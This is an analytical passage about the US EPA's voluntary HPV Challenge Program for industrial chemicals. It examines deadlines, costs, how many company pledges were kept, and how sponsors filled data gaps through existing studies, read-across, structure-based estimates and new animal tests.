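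1. Send EPA a commitment letter that named each chemical, gave a technical contact and chose a "start year".
2. In that year, make an initial submission: summaries of existing studies, and a test plan saying how the sponsor would fill each remaining gap in the SIDS.
3. Wait 120 days after the test plan appeared online, while EPA and anyone else commented on it.
4. Run any tests still needed, following OECD guidelines, and summarize the results. The final submission was the data set that the sponsor itself declared complete.

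The summaries had to be "robust", meaning detailed enough for an expert to judge a study without the full report. EPA asked for the full reports only from companies that volunteered after it had proposed its first test rule. The public would therefore mostly see each company's own account of its studies. EPA planned to post submissions after a simple check that they were complete, with a note that it had not yet reviewed their quality.

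Start years ran from 1999 to 2003. According to Environmental Protection, the plan avoided leaving too much work to the end by calling for at least 20% of the chemicals to start in 2000, at least 25% in each of the next two years, and no more than 25% in 2003. EPA's *Status Report on the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge Program* (2001) says that sponsors were to submit plans for categories in 2000 or 2001. That would leave time to test more chemicals in a category if data on some of them turned out to be a poor guide to the rest.

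Companies could also take part through a parallel international program of the International Council of Chemical Associations, which aimed to test and assess 1,000 chemicals by the end of 2004. Each company needed an OECD member country to co-sponsor its chemical. The company and the country prepared the data together, and the country submitted them for OECD governments to assess.

The international route required a hazard assessment and some exposure information, which were both optional for direct sponsors. But it gave the US public less chance to see work in progress, because companies did not send EPA their test plans to post. According to EPA, 851 of the 2,222 sponsored chemicals were on the international route alone by July 2004.

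Under the framework, the public would have continuous access to the program's status and results. EPA would post commitment letters, test plans and summaries, and the industry association would run a tracking site open to any sponsor. EDF said it would publish progress for each chemical and company. Outsiders could then see which companies were late, provided that everyone agreed on the deadline.

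### Were the final data due in 2004 or 2005?

By 2007, when the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) published *High Hopes, Low Marks*, its last assessment of the program, EDF and EPA had given different accounts of the deadline.

| Source | When testing had to end | When companies' final data were due | When the data had to be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Defense Fund, October 1998 | By 2004 | No separate date | No separate date |
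| EPA, October 2001 | End of 2004 | "No later than 2005" | By 2005 |
| EPA, 2004 | End of 2004 | December 31, 2005 | End of 2005 |
| Environmental Defense Fund, 2007 | No separate date | 2004 | 2005 |

The sources that date the end of testing all put it in 2004, but they disagree about whether companies then had another year to submit the results. EDF's reading, that they did not, fits the original announcement better because it leaves 2005 for EPA to publish the data. On EPA's reading, companies could submit data as late as the last day of 2005, which was also EPA's deadline for making it public.

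EPA's 2004 timeline also gave December 31, 2004 as the last date for test plans, the same day all new testing was supposed to be finished. A sponsor that submitted its plan on that date could not have waited 120 days for comments and then run a test by the deadline.

### The expected cost

EDF reported that the industry estimated the cost at $500 million to $700 million, while the industry association itself put it at more than $700 million in its announcement that day. EDF's range works out to about $179,000 to $250,000 for each of the 2,800 chemicals.

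For a chemical sold at the minimum of one million pounds a year, that cost comes to 3 to 4 cents a pound over the program's six years, and less per pound for chemicals sold in larger amounts. Even the lower cost estimate exceeds the OECD's highest estimate of $150,000, and neither announcement explained the difference. Sponsors later proposed fewer new tests than EPA had expected, so the actual cost may have been lower.

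### What the pledge left out

EPA encouraged sponsors to supply exposure data but did not require it, so the program could identify hazards but not risks. A company could keep its pledge in full without saying how many people came into contact with its chemical.

None of the SIDS tests was designed to detect hormone disruption, and EPA had a separate screening program for that. A reproductive test might detect some of the effects, such as lost fertility, but would not necessarily show the cause.

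The list of chemicals was fixed too. It came from companies' production reports for 1990, and EPA's *HPV Chemical List History* (1998) says the program did not cover about 500 chemicals newly reported as high-volume in 1994. Companies could include them in categories.

The terms also set no penalty for a broken pledge. EDF acknowledged in 2007 that because the program was voluntary, EPA had "limited recourse" if data were late or poor. EPA could propose a test rule for a chemical whose sponsor broke its pledge, but it would have to make the same legal findings the program was meant to avoid.

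A company also got the main benefit of its pledge before doing any of the work, because EPA left a chemical out of the proposed rule once it had a commitment letter. Companies that volunteered after EPA had proposed a rule had to show that work was under way and deliver the data within the time the proposed rule allowed to keep a chemical out of the final rule.

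## How many pledges were kept

By July 2007, sponsors had delivered data they considered complete for 959 of the 1,899 listed chemicals they had pledged to cover, or about half. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) calculated these figures in *High Hopes, Low Marks* by tracking every chemical on the program's original list through each stage. Data for the other half were two and a half years late by EDF's reading of the deadline and 18 months late by EPA's. The 959 include any data sets that arrived after the deadline, so companies probably kept fewer than half of their pledges on time.

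### From the original list to final data

| Stage, July 2007 | Chemicals | Share of original list | Share of chemicals left for industry | Share of sponsored chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the original list | 2,782 | 100% | | |
| Removed by EPA | 425 | 15% | | |
| Handled by OECD governments | 193 | 7% | | |
| Left for industry to sponsor | 2,164 | 78% | 100% | |
| Sponsored by companies | 1,899 | 68% | 88% | 100% |
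| With an initial submission | 1,515 | 54% | 70% | 80% |
| With a final submission | 959 | 34% | 44% | 51% |

EPA removed 327 of the 425 chemicals because companies no longer made or imported a million pounds of each a year. Another 53 were polymers or inorganic chemicals that should not have been on the list. EPA dropped the last 45 because SIDS data would have added nothing to what scientists knew about their hazards. Nearly all of those were natural products such as sugars, oils and fatty acids.

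OECD governments had taken on another 193 chemicals, and EPA did not ask companies to duplicate that work. Companies sponsored all but 265 of the remaining 2,164. EPA had said it would cover these "orphans" with test rules.

Sponsors had made an initial submission but no final one for 556 of the chemicals they sponsored, and had submitted nothing for another 384.

EDF defined "final" generously. For a chemical sponsored directly with EPA, it accepted any sign that the sponsor considered the data complete, even a remark in a revised test plan. In some cases EPA had not yet received or posted the final submission. EPA had also only begun to check final submissions for quality and gaps, so 959 is best read as the number of data sets that sponsors called complete.

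### How the choice of denominator changes the result

The percentages vary widely depending on which chemicals are in the denominator. Companies sponsored 88% of the chemicals left for them to sponsor, but 68% of the original list. They finished work on 51% of the chemicals they sponsored, which was 44% of those left for them to sponsor and 34% of the original list.

The 51% figure is the right one for judging whether companies kept their pledges, because a company that never sponsored a chemical had made no pledge to break. But it doesn't count the orphans, the chemicals no company sponsored, against industry. The 44% figure is fairer for judging how much of the data gap industry closed. The 34% figure is too harsh on companies because it counts against them the sugars that needed no testing and the chemicals that governments had taken over.

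It is less clear how to count the 327 chemicals that EPA removed for low production. Denison and Tracy (2012) objected in *No orphan left behind*, a post on EDF's blog, that companies reported their production too infrequently and incompletely for EPA to know how much of each chemical they were making. They wanted companies to be required to notify EPA before significantly increasing production or use of these chemicals.

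The removals also made sponsorship look better over time. Denison and Florini made a similar count at the end of 2002, when EPA had exempted only 151 chemicals and OECD governments were handling 187. Their figures imply that companies had then sponsored 1,923 of the 2,444 listed chemicals left for them, or 79%. By July 2007 the number of sponsored chemicals had fallen by 24, but the rate had risen to 88% because the pool had shrunk by 280 chemicals, nearly all of them through EPA's removals.

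EDF published two more completion rates in 2007, and neither matches the 51%, 44% or 34%. A pie chart at the front of its report shows final data sets for 40% of the original list. That would be about 1,110 chemicals, roughly 150 more than the 959 in the text. The extra ones seem to be chemicals that governments had handled. According to EDF, 387 chemicals in the OECD program lacked an initial submission. Companies had sponsored 353 of these, so the other 34 must have been among the 193 that governments took on. That leaves 159 government chemicals with at least a draft assessment, and if EDF counted all of them as final, the total is:

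959 + 159 = 1,118, and 1,118 ÷ 2,782 ≈ 40%

The same total explains why Environmental Defense (2007), as the group then called itself, said in its press release that 47% of the final data sets had come in. Dividing 1,118 by the 2,357 chemicals left after EPA's removals gives 47%. Both rates are reasonable measures of how many chemicals had data, but using them credits the program with work that no company had pledged to do.

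EDF understated the share of orphans when it described them as 10% of the chemicals eligible for sponsorship. The 265 orphans were 10% of the original list but 12% of the eligible chemicals.

None of these percentages reflects how much companies made of each chemical. EDF cites an estimate that about 300 chemicals, each produced at more than a billion pounds a year, account for over 99% of the tonnage of industrial chemicals. The share completed by weight could therefore have been far above or below 51%, depending on which of those chemicals were completed. EDF accepted that the program was providing basic data on the bulk of industrial chemicals by tonnage, which counts in industry's favor.

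### Direct sponsors and the international route

On EDF's count, the international route, which ran through the OECD, was behind direct sponsorship at both stages.

| July 2007 | Direct | International |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored chemicals | 1,165 | 734 |
| With an initial submission | 1,134 (97%) | 381 (52%) |
| With a final submission | 629 (54%) | 330 (45%) |
| Final submissions as a share of initial ones | 55% | 87% |

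The gap of 45 points at the first stage is misleading, because an initial submission meant different things on the two routes. A direct sponsor had only to summarize existing studies and say how it would fill the gaps. The OECD program did not require a test plan, so EDF usually had to wait for a draft assessment report, which a company wrote after it had filled the gaps. By then most of the work was over. Of the 256 international chemicals with an assessment report, 246 had completed the OECD process. (The other 125 international chemicals with an initial submission had a test plan at EPA, most often because the United States was the country sponsoring them at the OECD.)

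The nine-point gap in final submissions is a better comparison, though the standards differed there too. Direct sponsors declared their own data complete, while on the international route OECD governments usually had to agree to the assessment. If EDF had counted only the direct data sets that EPA approved, the direct route might have lost its lead.

The international process had more steps that could cause delay. A company had to agree on the draft with its sponsor country, which then submitted it to the other OECD governments. Those governments discussed it at a meeting and sometimes sent it back for more work. EDF conceded that companies using this process arguably had less control over timing, but it still considered the missing reports long overdue because EPA had accepted international sponsorship only from companies that committed to finish by the end of 2004.

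They were never close to meeting that date. EPA reported that by July 2004, with five months to go, only 229 of the 974 chemicals on the international route had been through an OECD assessment meeting. (The 974 include 123 that companies had also sponsored directly.) Chemicals scheduled earlier were barely further along. Of the 674 scheduled for 2001 or earlier, 166 (25%) had been through a meeting, compared with 24% overall.

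Denison and Florini found that sponsors had moved more than 230 commitments from the direct route to the international route in 2002 alone, and that many of these chemicals were still at an early stage there. A company that switched no longer had to publish a test plan and take comments on it. It is unclear whether companies switched for that reason, since a firm that sold the same chemical in several countries also had good reason to prepare one set of data for all of them.

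Nearly all direct sponsors produced a plan, but 505 chemicals with an initial submission still had no final submission. Part of the delay began before sponsors submitted their plans. By the end of 2002, with a year left to submit, they had submitted plans for only 57% of the chemicals committed to the direct route, and hundreds of sponsors had put off starting.

EPA's slow reviews also contributed, since EPA asked sponsors to respond within 60 days to its comments on their plans, and they couldn't do so until the comments arrived. By March 2005, EPA had reviewed eight of the 61 submissions whose comment period was over. In July 2007 it still had overdue comments on 31 submissions, 21 of them more than six months late. But a submission covered about three chemicals on average, so these 31 would account for roughly 100 of the 505 unfinished chemicals, and most of the delay must have had other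 causes.

Some companies with many chemicals did keep to the schedule. For each company with at least ten direct commitments, Denison and Florini counted the plans that were more than a year overdue at the end of 2002. BASF had 35 commitments and Arizona Chemical had 42, and neither had any plans that late. Vulcan Chemicals was more than a year late on nine of its 14 chemicals, and Aztec Peroxides on all ten. Companies that gave the schedule priority could evidently meet it, at least for the first submission.

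### What EPA, the industry and EDF each counted

EPA published its last full progress report in December 2004. EPA (2004) said the report "highlights the accomplishments" of the partnership with industry and environmentalists, and the report described "outstanding progress". It reported that companies had sponsored 2,222 chemicals and that direct sponsors had submitted test plans for 1,266 of their 1,371 chemicals, or 92%.

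Both figures measured early steps. The 92% covered plans and left out the international route, where EPA's figure was 24%. EPA had a good reason not to report a completion rate, since on its timeline final data were not due for another year. It acknowledged that 24 sponsors were late with plans for 47 chemicals. It had written to late sponsors that April and expected the missing plans by the end of the year. Two and a half years later, EDF found that 31 directly sponsored chemicals on the original list still had no plan.

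The total of 2,222 also overstates how much of the list of about 2,800 chemicals companies sponsored, because it includes many chemicals that were not on the list. EDF counted 373 of these in 2007. Companies had taken 101 from the 1994 list of high-volume chemicals, while the other 272 were not high-volume chemicals and were typically sponsored as members of a category. EPA's reported total of about 2,260 for June 2007 must have included the 373, because adding them to the 1,899 sponsored chemicals on the list gives 2,272. Dividing EPA's total by 2,800 suggests that companies sponsored about 80% of the list, but the true share was 68%.

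The American Chemistry Council (ACC) went further than EPA. According to EDF, the ACC repeatedly claimed that the program was finished and had already provided complete data for more than 2,200 chemicals. EDF cited fact sheets, articles and presentations by ACC staff, and Michael Walls's testimony for the ACC to a U.S. Senate committee in August 2006. EDF was paraphrasing an opponent, but Walls made a similar but milder claim to a journalist. *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation* (Black, 2005) quotes him as saying that the program assured EPA of "adequate information on which to base current risk management decisions".

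The ACC's 2,200 matches the number of chemicals that companies had sponsored, but far fewer had final data sets. EDF's total comes to 1,195, including the 236 that sponsors had finished of the 373 chemicals from outside the list. If EDF reported the claim accurately, the ACC's figure included about a thousand chemicals for which companies had promised data but not yet finished the work.

EDF gave industry a D overall, with a B-plus for sponsorship, a B-minus for the number of initial submissions, a C-plus for their quality, and Fs for final submissions and public access to information. It gave EPA a C-minus overall, with a B-minus for reviewing submissions, a C-minus for public access, and a D for slow progress on test rules.

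For the three industry grades based on counts, EDF used the standard American classroom scale, on which 80% to 90% earns a B and anything below 60% is an F. A grade can therefore depend on the choice of denominator. EDF graded sponsorship on the 88% figure, but the 68% figure would have earned a D. Final submissions, at 51%, would have received an F with any of the three denominators.

EDF's overall grade of D for industry involved more judgment. The five component grades average about 1.7 on the usual four-point scale, a C-minus, the same grade EPA received. The D implies that EDF gave the failing grades extra weight. That is defensible because the program's purpose was to produce the final data, but the individual counts are better evidence than the overall grade.

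### Who kept count

According to EDF, the industry abandoned its promised tracking website after some early efforts.

The last revision of EPA's *1990 HPV Challenge Program Chemical List* is dated January 20, 2006. Its entry for propane lists eight sponsors, including Dow, Huntsman and a petroleum industry group, most with a start year of 2000 or 2001. It also records that a test plan exists for the category "Petroleum Gas". The list has columns for commitments and test plans but none for final data, so it doesn't show whether propane's sponsors supplied the data they had promised.

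EDF filled the gap with its HPV Tracker, a public spreadsheet that could be searched and sorted. It covered both routes and recorded commitments, test plans, revisions and comments for every chemical and sponsor. EDF updated it 17 times in three years, and much of the 2007 report card is based on it. EDF was not neutral, since it had helped design the program and had become its most persistent critic. But it used documents that EPA had posted and data that EPA staff supplied, and it published the results chemical by chemical, so a company could have used the documents to dispute an incorrect score.

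EPA's second tool was the High Production Volume Information System, a searchable database of test results. EPA began serious work on it only in mid-2004 and planned to release it by early 2005, but the first public version opened in April 2006, after both versions of the deadline for final data had passed. A year later it held data from 348 submissions covering 873 chemicals. Many sponsors had sent their summaries as ordinary documents, so staff had to enter most of the data by hand. The database did not readily distinguish initial submissions from final ones, so it was poorly suited to counting completed pledges.

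As a result, the only current figures on whether companies had kept their pledges came from a campaign group that had volunteered to compile them, and the ACC could call the program complete without contradicting any official count.

### Counts after 2007

EPA appears never to have published a final count of completed data sets. Its archived web page *HPV Program Progress Reports* lists only the reports of October 2001 and December 2004. By May 2009, EPA had closed the sponsorship part of the program and declared it a success. As evidence, EPA's *Basic Information* said that companies had sponsored over 2,200 chemicals as of June 2007, and had submitted about 6,500 published and 8,100 previously unpublished studies. The number of studies had grown by about a quarter since 2004, but neither the sponsorship count nor the study count shows how many chemicals had a full data set.

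In May 2009, EDF's Richard Denison wrote in a blog post, *(How) Can ChAMP get back on track?*, that EPA had received final data sets for "some 1,200 chemicals". This is the nearest thing to a later completion count, but it may not show progress from 959. EDF had counted 1,195 in 2007 when it included chemicals from outside the list, and Denison may have been rounding that figure. Charles Auer, EPA's former toxics director, wrote two long replies to the post. He disputed whether a chemical needed a complete data set before EPA could screen it, but did not challenge the number.

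Bishop and colleagues counted 428 test plans that sponsors had submitted by January 2010, covering 1,420 chemicals, up from 353 plans covering 1,266 chemicals in July 2004. EPA put the number of directly sponsored chemicals at about 1,400, so nearly all of them probably had a plan by 2010. Sponsors had revised 330 of the 428 plans, but a revision could mean that a sponsor had finished its work or only that it had answered EPA's comments, so these figures do not give a completion rate either.

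GAO's reviews did not establish how many pledges were kept. In June 2005, GAO wrote that it was unclear whether the program would produce enough information for EPA to determine chemicals' risks. Its lead analyst, David Bennett, told Black in December 2005 that he would hesitate to say how successful the program was, because EPA had not received all the data that industry had promised. In August 2006, GAO told the Senate that companies had still not agreed to provide data on more than 200 of the chemicals. GAO reviewed EPA's work on existing chemicals again in 2013, but this time it looked at a newer list of 83 priority chemicals. It found that EPA lacked the toxicity and exposure data it needed for 58 of them.

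The EPA Office of Inspector General (2010) examined a related program, the agency's review of new chemicals. A year later it evaluated a separate voluntary program on children's exposure to chemicals and concluded that the program had not met its goals for protecting children's health (*EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals*, 2011).

Some pledges were still unfulfilled in January 2012, when Denison and Tracy wrote that companies had not yet tested some sponsored chemicals and had provided incomplete data for others. They asked EPA to order the missing tests. They gave no new count but referred readers to EDF's report card. In January 2021, EPA's web page *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks* still described the program by the number of chemicals companies had sponsored as of June 2007.

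## How sponsors filled the gaps, mostly without new tests

A sponsor could complete its data set without running any new tests. For each endpoint, it could submit an existing study of the chemical, infer the result from tests on similar chemicals (read-across), estimate it from the chemical's structure with a computer model, or run a new test. In the plans that EPA had analyzed by June 2004, sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the endpoints.

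| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing study | A report or article on the chemical itself | A measured result | The study was too small, badly run or too poorly described to judge |
| Read-across | Tests on similar chemicals, and a reason to expect similar behavior | A range, a trend or a verdict such as "similarly toxic" | The chemicals differ in a way that matters, for example in what the body turns them into |
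| Computer estimate | The chemical's structure, sometimes with properties such as solubility | A number, or a yes or no | The model has no data on molecules of that kind |
| New test | A sample of the chemical, and animals or cells | A measured result | The chemical is unsuitable for the test, for example because it won't dissolve |

### Deciding whether an old study was good enough

EPA's *Determining the Adequacy of Existing Data* (1999) described two stages sponsors could use to check old studies. In the first stage, a sponsor checked a toxicity study for basic facts: the substance and its purity, the species, the number of animals at each dose, the doses, the length and route of exposure, the statistics, and whether there was an untreated comparison group. Sponsors usually set aside a study that was missing any of these, and if nothing else covered the endpoint, they had a gap to fill.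 In the second stage, an expert judged whether the study answered the question. Studies that followed OECD or equivalent guidelines went straight to the second stage.

EPA also approved of a scale that Klimisch and colleagues had published in 1997, which gives each toxicity study one of four codes:

- **1:** reliable without restrictions
- **2:** reliable with restrictions
- **3:** not reliable
- **4:** not assignable, because there is too little detail to judge

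EPA would normally reject a study with a code of 3 or 4, but it said that several weak studies together could be enough to fill an endpoint. For example, a sponsor might have several repeated-dose studies that each used too few animals or doses to stand alone, but that all showed damage to the same organ at about the same dose. EPA was also willing to accept an old lethality study with two or three animals per dose instead of the usual five.

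The codes measure how well a laboratory carried out and described a study, which is some guide to whether the result is right. But sponsors assigned the codes, often to their own studies, and the public usually saw only the sponsors' summaries. EPA used the same guidance when it reviewed studies for its first test rule, and did not always accept older studies that had departed from the test guidelines.

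A retest of benzene phosphinic acid produced results close to those of an older study. Bishop and colleagues report that a 1981 feeding study found no harm at 863 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. EPA still asked for a new test, and in 2003 the sponsor ran a 28-day study that put the harmless dose at 779 for males and 859 for females, both within 10% of the earlier figure. This is a single case, however, and Bishop and colleagues, who worked for PETA, chose it as an example of needless testing.

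### Read-across within a category

A category is a group of chemicals that should behave alike, or change in a regular way from one to the next, because their structures are similar. EPA's *Development of Chemical Categories in the HPV Challenge Program* asked sponsors to draw up a grid of chemicals and endpoints and mark the cells that already had sound data. The sponsor then looked for a pattern, proposed enough tests to confirm it, and inferred the results for the remaining cells. If the new results did not fit the pattern, the sponsor had to redraw the category, test more of its members or give it up. Each endpoint needed data on at least one chemical, but a chemical could belong to the category without any data of its own.

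EPA illustrated the method with an example adapted from the OECD's program, a group of five alpha-olefins. These are chains of carbon and hydrogen with a double bond at one end, and each is two carbons longer than the last. The plan was to fill gaps by testing the shortest and longest chains and inferring the results for those in between. Three of the endpoints came out as follows.

| | Hexene (6 carbons) | Octene (8) | Decene (10) | Dodecene (12) | Tetradecene (14) |
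|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water (mg per liter) | 50 | 4.1 | Inferred | Inferred | 0.0004 |
| Highest repeated dose with no effect in males (mg per kg) | 101 | 50 | Inferred | Inferred | 100 |
| Highest dose with no effect on reproduction or offspring (mg per kg) | Over 1,000 | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Over 1,000 |

Seven of the 15 results are inferences. Decene and dodecene have no measurements in any of the three rows. For reproductive harm, only the chemicals at the two ends of the series have measurements, and the results for the other three are inferred from them.

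Octene's solubility result arrived late, so it can be used to test the method. If each added pair of carbons reduces solubility by the same factor, the values at the two ends of the series imply a factor of about 19 and a solubility for octene of about 2.7 milligrams per liter. The measured value was 4.1, which is close for a property that varies more than a hundred-thousandfold across the series.

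The repeated-dose row is less consistent. Octene's no-effect dose in males was 50 milligrams per kilogram, lower than one would expect from hexene and tetradecene, which both showed no effect at about 100. This may only reflect the doses each laboratory chose, since a study has to test a dose to show that it is harmless. EPA interpreted the pattern as showing no difference between the two ends of the series. That is probably fair for a first screening, but a chemical in the middle of a series can still be more toxic than those at either end.

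Many of the categories in the HPV Challenge were harder to define than this one. EPA sorted categories into three types. The chemicals in "traditional" categories, like the alpha-olefins, share a chemical group or grow by regular steps. The second type consists of mixtures, such as long-chain fatty acids, that have similar ingredients and differ only in their proportions. The third consists of process streams, mostly from oil refining, whose ingredients differ in structure. For these, the usual assumption is that one component, such as the aromatic compounds, determines how toxic each stream is. Petroleum products were a large part of the program, and one American Petroleum Institute group sponsored 392 chemicals, more than a quarter of those that companies sponsored directly.

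In two petroleum categories, sponsors used a few tests to represent many products. For fuel oils, the ACC proposed fish tests on two representative oils. The results, in 2004, fell within the range that its plan had already reported for similar products. For petroleum gases, the American Petroleum Institute group first proposed several separate tests on each of ethane, propane, butane and isobutane. After EPA and animal protection groups commented, the Institute group ran one combined test on each gas and found no effects or very minor ones. Despite EPA's disagreement, it refused to test methane because methane is everywhere in the environment and bacteria in the human gut produce it.

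By July 2004, 114 of the 353 test plans were for categories, and these covered 1,027 of the 1,266 chemicals, or 81%. The categories averaged nine chemicals each, about the size of the largest categories in the OECD program when EPA wrote its guidance, which had eight to ten. Sponsors also drew on data from another 621 "supporting" chemicals. EPA had warned that big categories tend to be unwieldy, though it allowed them where toxicity was generally low. It found that about 30% of the categories, as first proposed, needed more information or restructuring.

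EPA had asked sponsors to finish with an analysis showing that the category still made sense once the new data were in. But the agency was slow to explain what that analysis should contain. Sponsors did not receive EPA's *Supplemental Guidance for Final Category Analysis* until July 2005, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, half a year after all testing was supposed to have ended.

### Estimates from structure

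Whether EPA accepted a computer estimate depended on what was being estimated. EPA's *The Use of Structure-Activity Relationships (SAR) in the High Production Volume Chemicals* allowed estimates of physical properties, and of how fast sunlight or water breaks a chemical down, if no measurement existed. It did not allow estimates of breakdown by microbes. Estimates of toxicity to fish, water fleas, algae or people had to come with test data on a closely related chemical. EPA explained that most of the models for human health had not been validated.

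*Estimating the Extent of the Health Hazard Posed by High-Production Volume Chemicals* (Cunningham and Rosenkranz, 2001) applied one such model to 200 HPV chemicals. The program cuts the molecules of chemicals already tested in laboratories into fragments of two to ten atoms, not counting hydrogen, and identifies the fragments that occur mainly in toxic chemicals. If a new molecule contains one of these fragments, the program predicts that it is toxic, gives a probability for that prediction, and looks for other features that raise or lower its potency. If the molecule contains none, the program classes it as inactive.

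That default is a weakness for unfamiliar types of molecule, because the program gives the same answer for them as for well-studied, harmless ones. The authors measured accuracy by holding back some of the tested chemicals and predicting their results. The models were right for 87% of the chemicals in a bacterial test of DNA damage but only 66% in a test for chromosome damage in cell cultures, which is one of the tests sponsors could use to complete a SIDS data set. They were right for about 75% when predicting harm to unborn offspring. If the 66% held for the 200 HPV chemicals, the model would have been wrong about chromosome damage for about 68 of them.

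The model did better at estimating how common a hazard was. It predicted that 19.5% of the HPV chemicals would cause mutations in Salmonella bacteria, and other researchers had found that 20% of 46 laboratory-tested HPV chemicals did. But false positives and false negatives can cancel out in an overall percentage. A sponsor needed to know about its own chemical, so EPA was right to insist on some measured data.

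### When a new test was worth running

A new test avoids these assumptions, but it costs money and usually uses animals. EPA had estimated that a full set of tests for a chemical with no existing data would cost a company about $250,000. A standard fish test used about 60 fish. A combined test for reproductive and developmental harm used about 580 mammals, and separate tests for the two used about 1,160 each.

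Some tests could not have produced much useful information. Butyllithium reacts so strongly with air, moisture and animal tissue that its maker, FMC, refused to test it on animals, and EPA agreed. The Pine Chemicals Association acknowledged that rosin, a substance from pine trees, hardly dissolves in water, but still tested it and related substances on fish, water fleas and algae. It found no toxicity, which may be more because little of the substances reached the organisms than because the substances were harmless.

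### What share came from each source

EPA counted endpoints in plans whose comment period ended by June 2004. Bishop and colleagues made a later count, using the latest documents EPA had posted by January 2010. EPA published the shares from its count in a chart, and this table's ranges for existing data and estimates are EDF's figures from that chart.

| | EPA, 2004 | Bishop and colleagues, 2012 |
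|---|---|---|
| Test plans | 344 | 428, covering 1,420 chemicals |
| Endpoints | Physical properties, environmental fate, aquatic toxicity and human health | Only those that might need animal data: five on health, and toxicity to fish |
| Existing studies | 50–60% | 27% |
| Read-across and other estimates | 30–40% | 55%, read-across alone |
| New tests | Under 10% | 6.6%, animal tests alone |
| Reasons why no test was needed | No separate figure | 9.2% |

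(In the later count, non-animal methods such as tests in cell cultures accounted for another 1.2%. Exemptions for chemicals that stay inside sealed equipment made up less than 1%.)

EPA's figure for new tests is roughly consistent with the count by Bishop and colleagues, who found 349 new animal tests, or about one for every four chemicals. Six endpoints for each of 1,420 chemicals would make 8,520 endpoints, and EPA's 6.6% of that is about 560. EPA's number should be higher because a combined test can fill two or three endpoints at once, and because EPA also included tests that use no vertebrate animals.

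The gap between 50–60% and 27% for existing studies is harder to explain. Part of it is probably due to EPA's count including physical properties such as boiling points, many of which can be looked up in a handbook. It is also unclear whether EPA counted each category once or every chemical in it. Its 344 plans covered 112 categories and 232 single chemicals, so if it counted each category once, categories would make up only a third of the total. Chemicals in categories made up 79% of the later count, which would give read-across far more weight.

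The 1997 and 1998 studies counted only public data on each chemical itself, so the 55% from read-across and the unpublished part of the 27% don't contradict them. Bishop and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the wide availability of existing results and data on similar chemicals "contrasts sharply" with those studies.

### What the unpublished studies covered

Sponsors had submitted 11,601 existing studies by June 2004, and 6,801 of them (59%) had not been published.

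| Type of study | Existing studies | Share unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Acute toxicity to mammals | 2,278 | 74% |
| Acute toxicity to fish, water fleas and algae | 1,912 | 75% |
| Repeated-dose toxicity | 1,238 | 55% |
| Genetic toxicity | 2,368 | 49% |
| Reproductive and developmental toxicity | 890 | 48% |
| Breakdown by microbes | 898 | 66% |
| Physical properties | 2,017 | 40% |

Acute tests made up almost half of the unpublished studies, while reproductive and developmental tests made up only 6%. In EDF's 1997 sample, however, far more chemicals lacked a reproductive test than an acute one. The 431 unpublished reproductive and developmental studies were still valuable, since these tests are among the most expensive in the set. But in the total of 6,801, a boiling point counts as much as a study of birth defects.

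By EDF's estimate, unpublished studies filled only 30–35% of endpoints, so EPA overstated the case when it concluded that "most of the data existed, but were simply unpublished." EDF's estimate is itself rough. It matches the result of multiplying the 50–60% of endpoints that had existing data by the 59% of studies that were unpublished, which would be correct only if published and unpublished studies were spread evenly across endpoints.

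### Too many substitutes, or too few?

EDF thought sponsors had relied too much on substitutes for testing, which they had a financial reason to do. It worried that a company might accept a computer estimate when the result was favorable but run a real test when it wasn't, so it wanted companies to report every result, whichever method produced it. EDF accepted estimates for screening, but considered them less suitable for full risk assessments or for deciding how to control a chemical. It also pointed out that read-across and computer models depend on test data, so they cannot improve if laboratories stop producing it.

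EDF also noticed a conflict in the industry's position. The ACC estimated the cost at $500 million, which would have paid for full testing of 2,000 chemicals, more than companies had sponsored from the original list. Yet the ACC also maintained that the industry had held most of the data all along.

The percentages alone do not prove EDF's case. EDF counted unpublished studies as alternatives to testing, although they are still tests of the chemical. And if a category is sound, read-across is meant to fill most of its cells. The objections that EDF and EPA raised to many individual proposals are better evidence. EDF did not oppose substitutes in principle, since it was a partner in TestSmart, the project that produced Cunningham and Rosenkranz's study and aimed to collect the data with fewer animals.

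Bishop and colleagues had the opposite complaint, that sponsors proposed animal tests they could have avoided. Sponsors proposed 29 tests for chromosome damage in live animals, although a cell-culture test was available, and only six of the proposals gave the justification that EPA required. They also proposed 18 fish tests on chemicals for which EPA's guidance recommended testing water fleas instead, and EPA accepted 16 of them. Sponsors used EPA's program for predicting aquatic toxicity without data on a similar chemical only 29 times, and EPA rejected 11 of those predictions. Sponsors also missed chances to group similar chemicals into one category.

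The authors estimated that the program used about 127,000 animals, compared with a possible 3.5 million if no data had existed and sponsors had run a separate test for every endpoint. EPA had recommended combined tests from early on, which would have lowered the total to 994,000. Against that fairer baseline, existing data, read-across and other substitutes reduced animal use by an estimated 87%. To arrive at the 127,000, the authors multiplied the tests in each sponsor's latest plan by the usual number of animals per test. Where a sponsor had not answered EPA's comments, they assumed it would do what EPA had asked.

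EPA's reviews hardly changed the total. The agency told sponsors to drop or replace 111 of their 334 proposed tests, which would have saved about 36,000 animals, but it also asked for 154 more tests, which would have used about 57,000. Sponsors refused 79 of these, including 46 combined tests for reproductive or developmental harm. In the animal protection groups' view, the refusals saved about 28,500 animals, while in EDF's view, some of the refusals probably left gaps that needed a test.

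Both complaints can be right, because they are mostly about different cases. A sponsor could define one category too broadly and, in another plan, run a pointless fish test. The two groups actually disagree about doubtful cases, where EDF would more often test and PETA would more often infer. The right choice depends partly on how often the inferences were correct.

### Were the inferred results accurate?

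The best way to check the inferred results would be to pick some at random, run the tests and compare. A cheaper way is to hide a result that a laboratory has already measured and see whether it can be predicted from the other chemicals in its category. EPA and the European Commission had already compared structure-based predictions with test data for over a hundred new chemicals. No one seems to have done a similar study of the results that sponsors inferred in the HPV Challenge.

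The fuel oil tests supported read-across, because the two oils were about as toxic to fish as the existing data implied. But this was an easy case, since scientists already understood how such oils harm fish. Reproductive and developmental harm is harder to predict, and a wrong inference there could matter much more. The fish results are only weak evidence that read-across would work for those harms.

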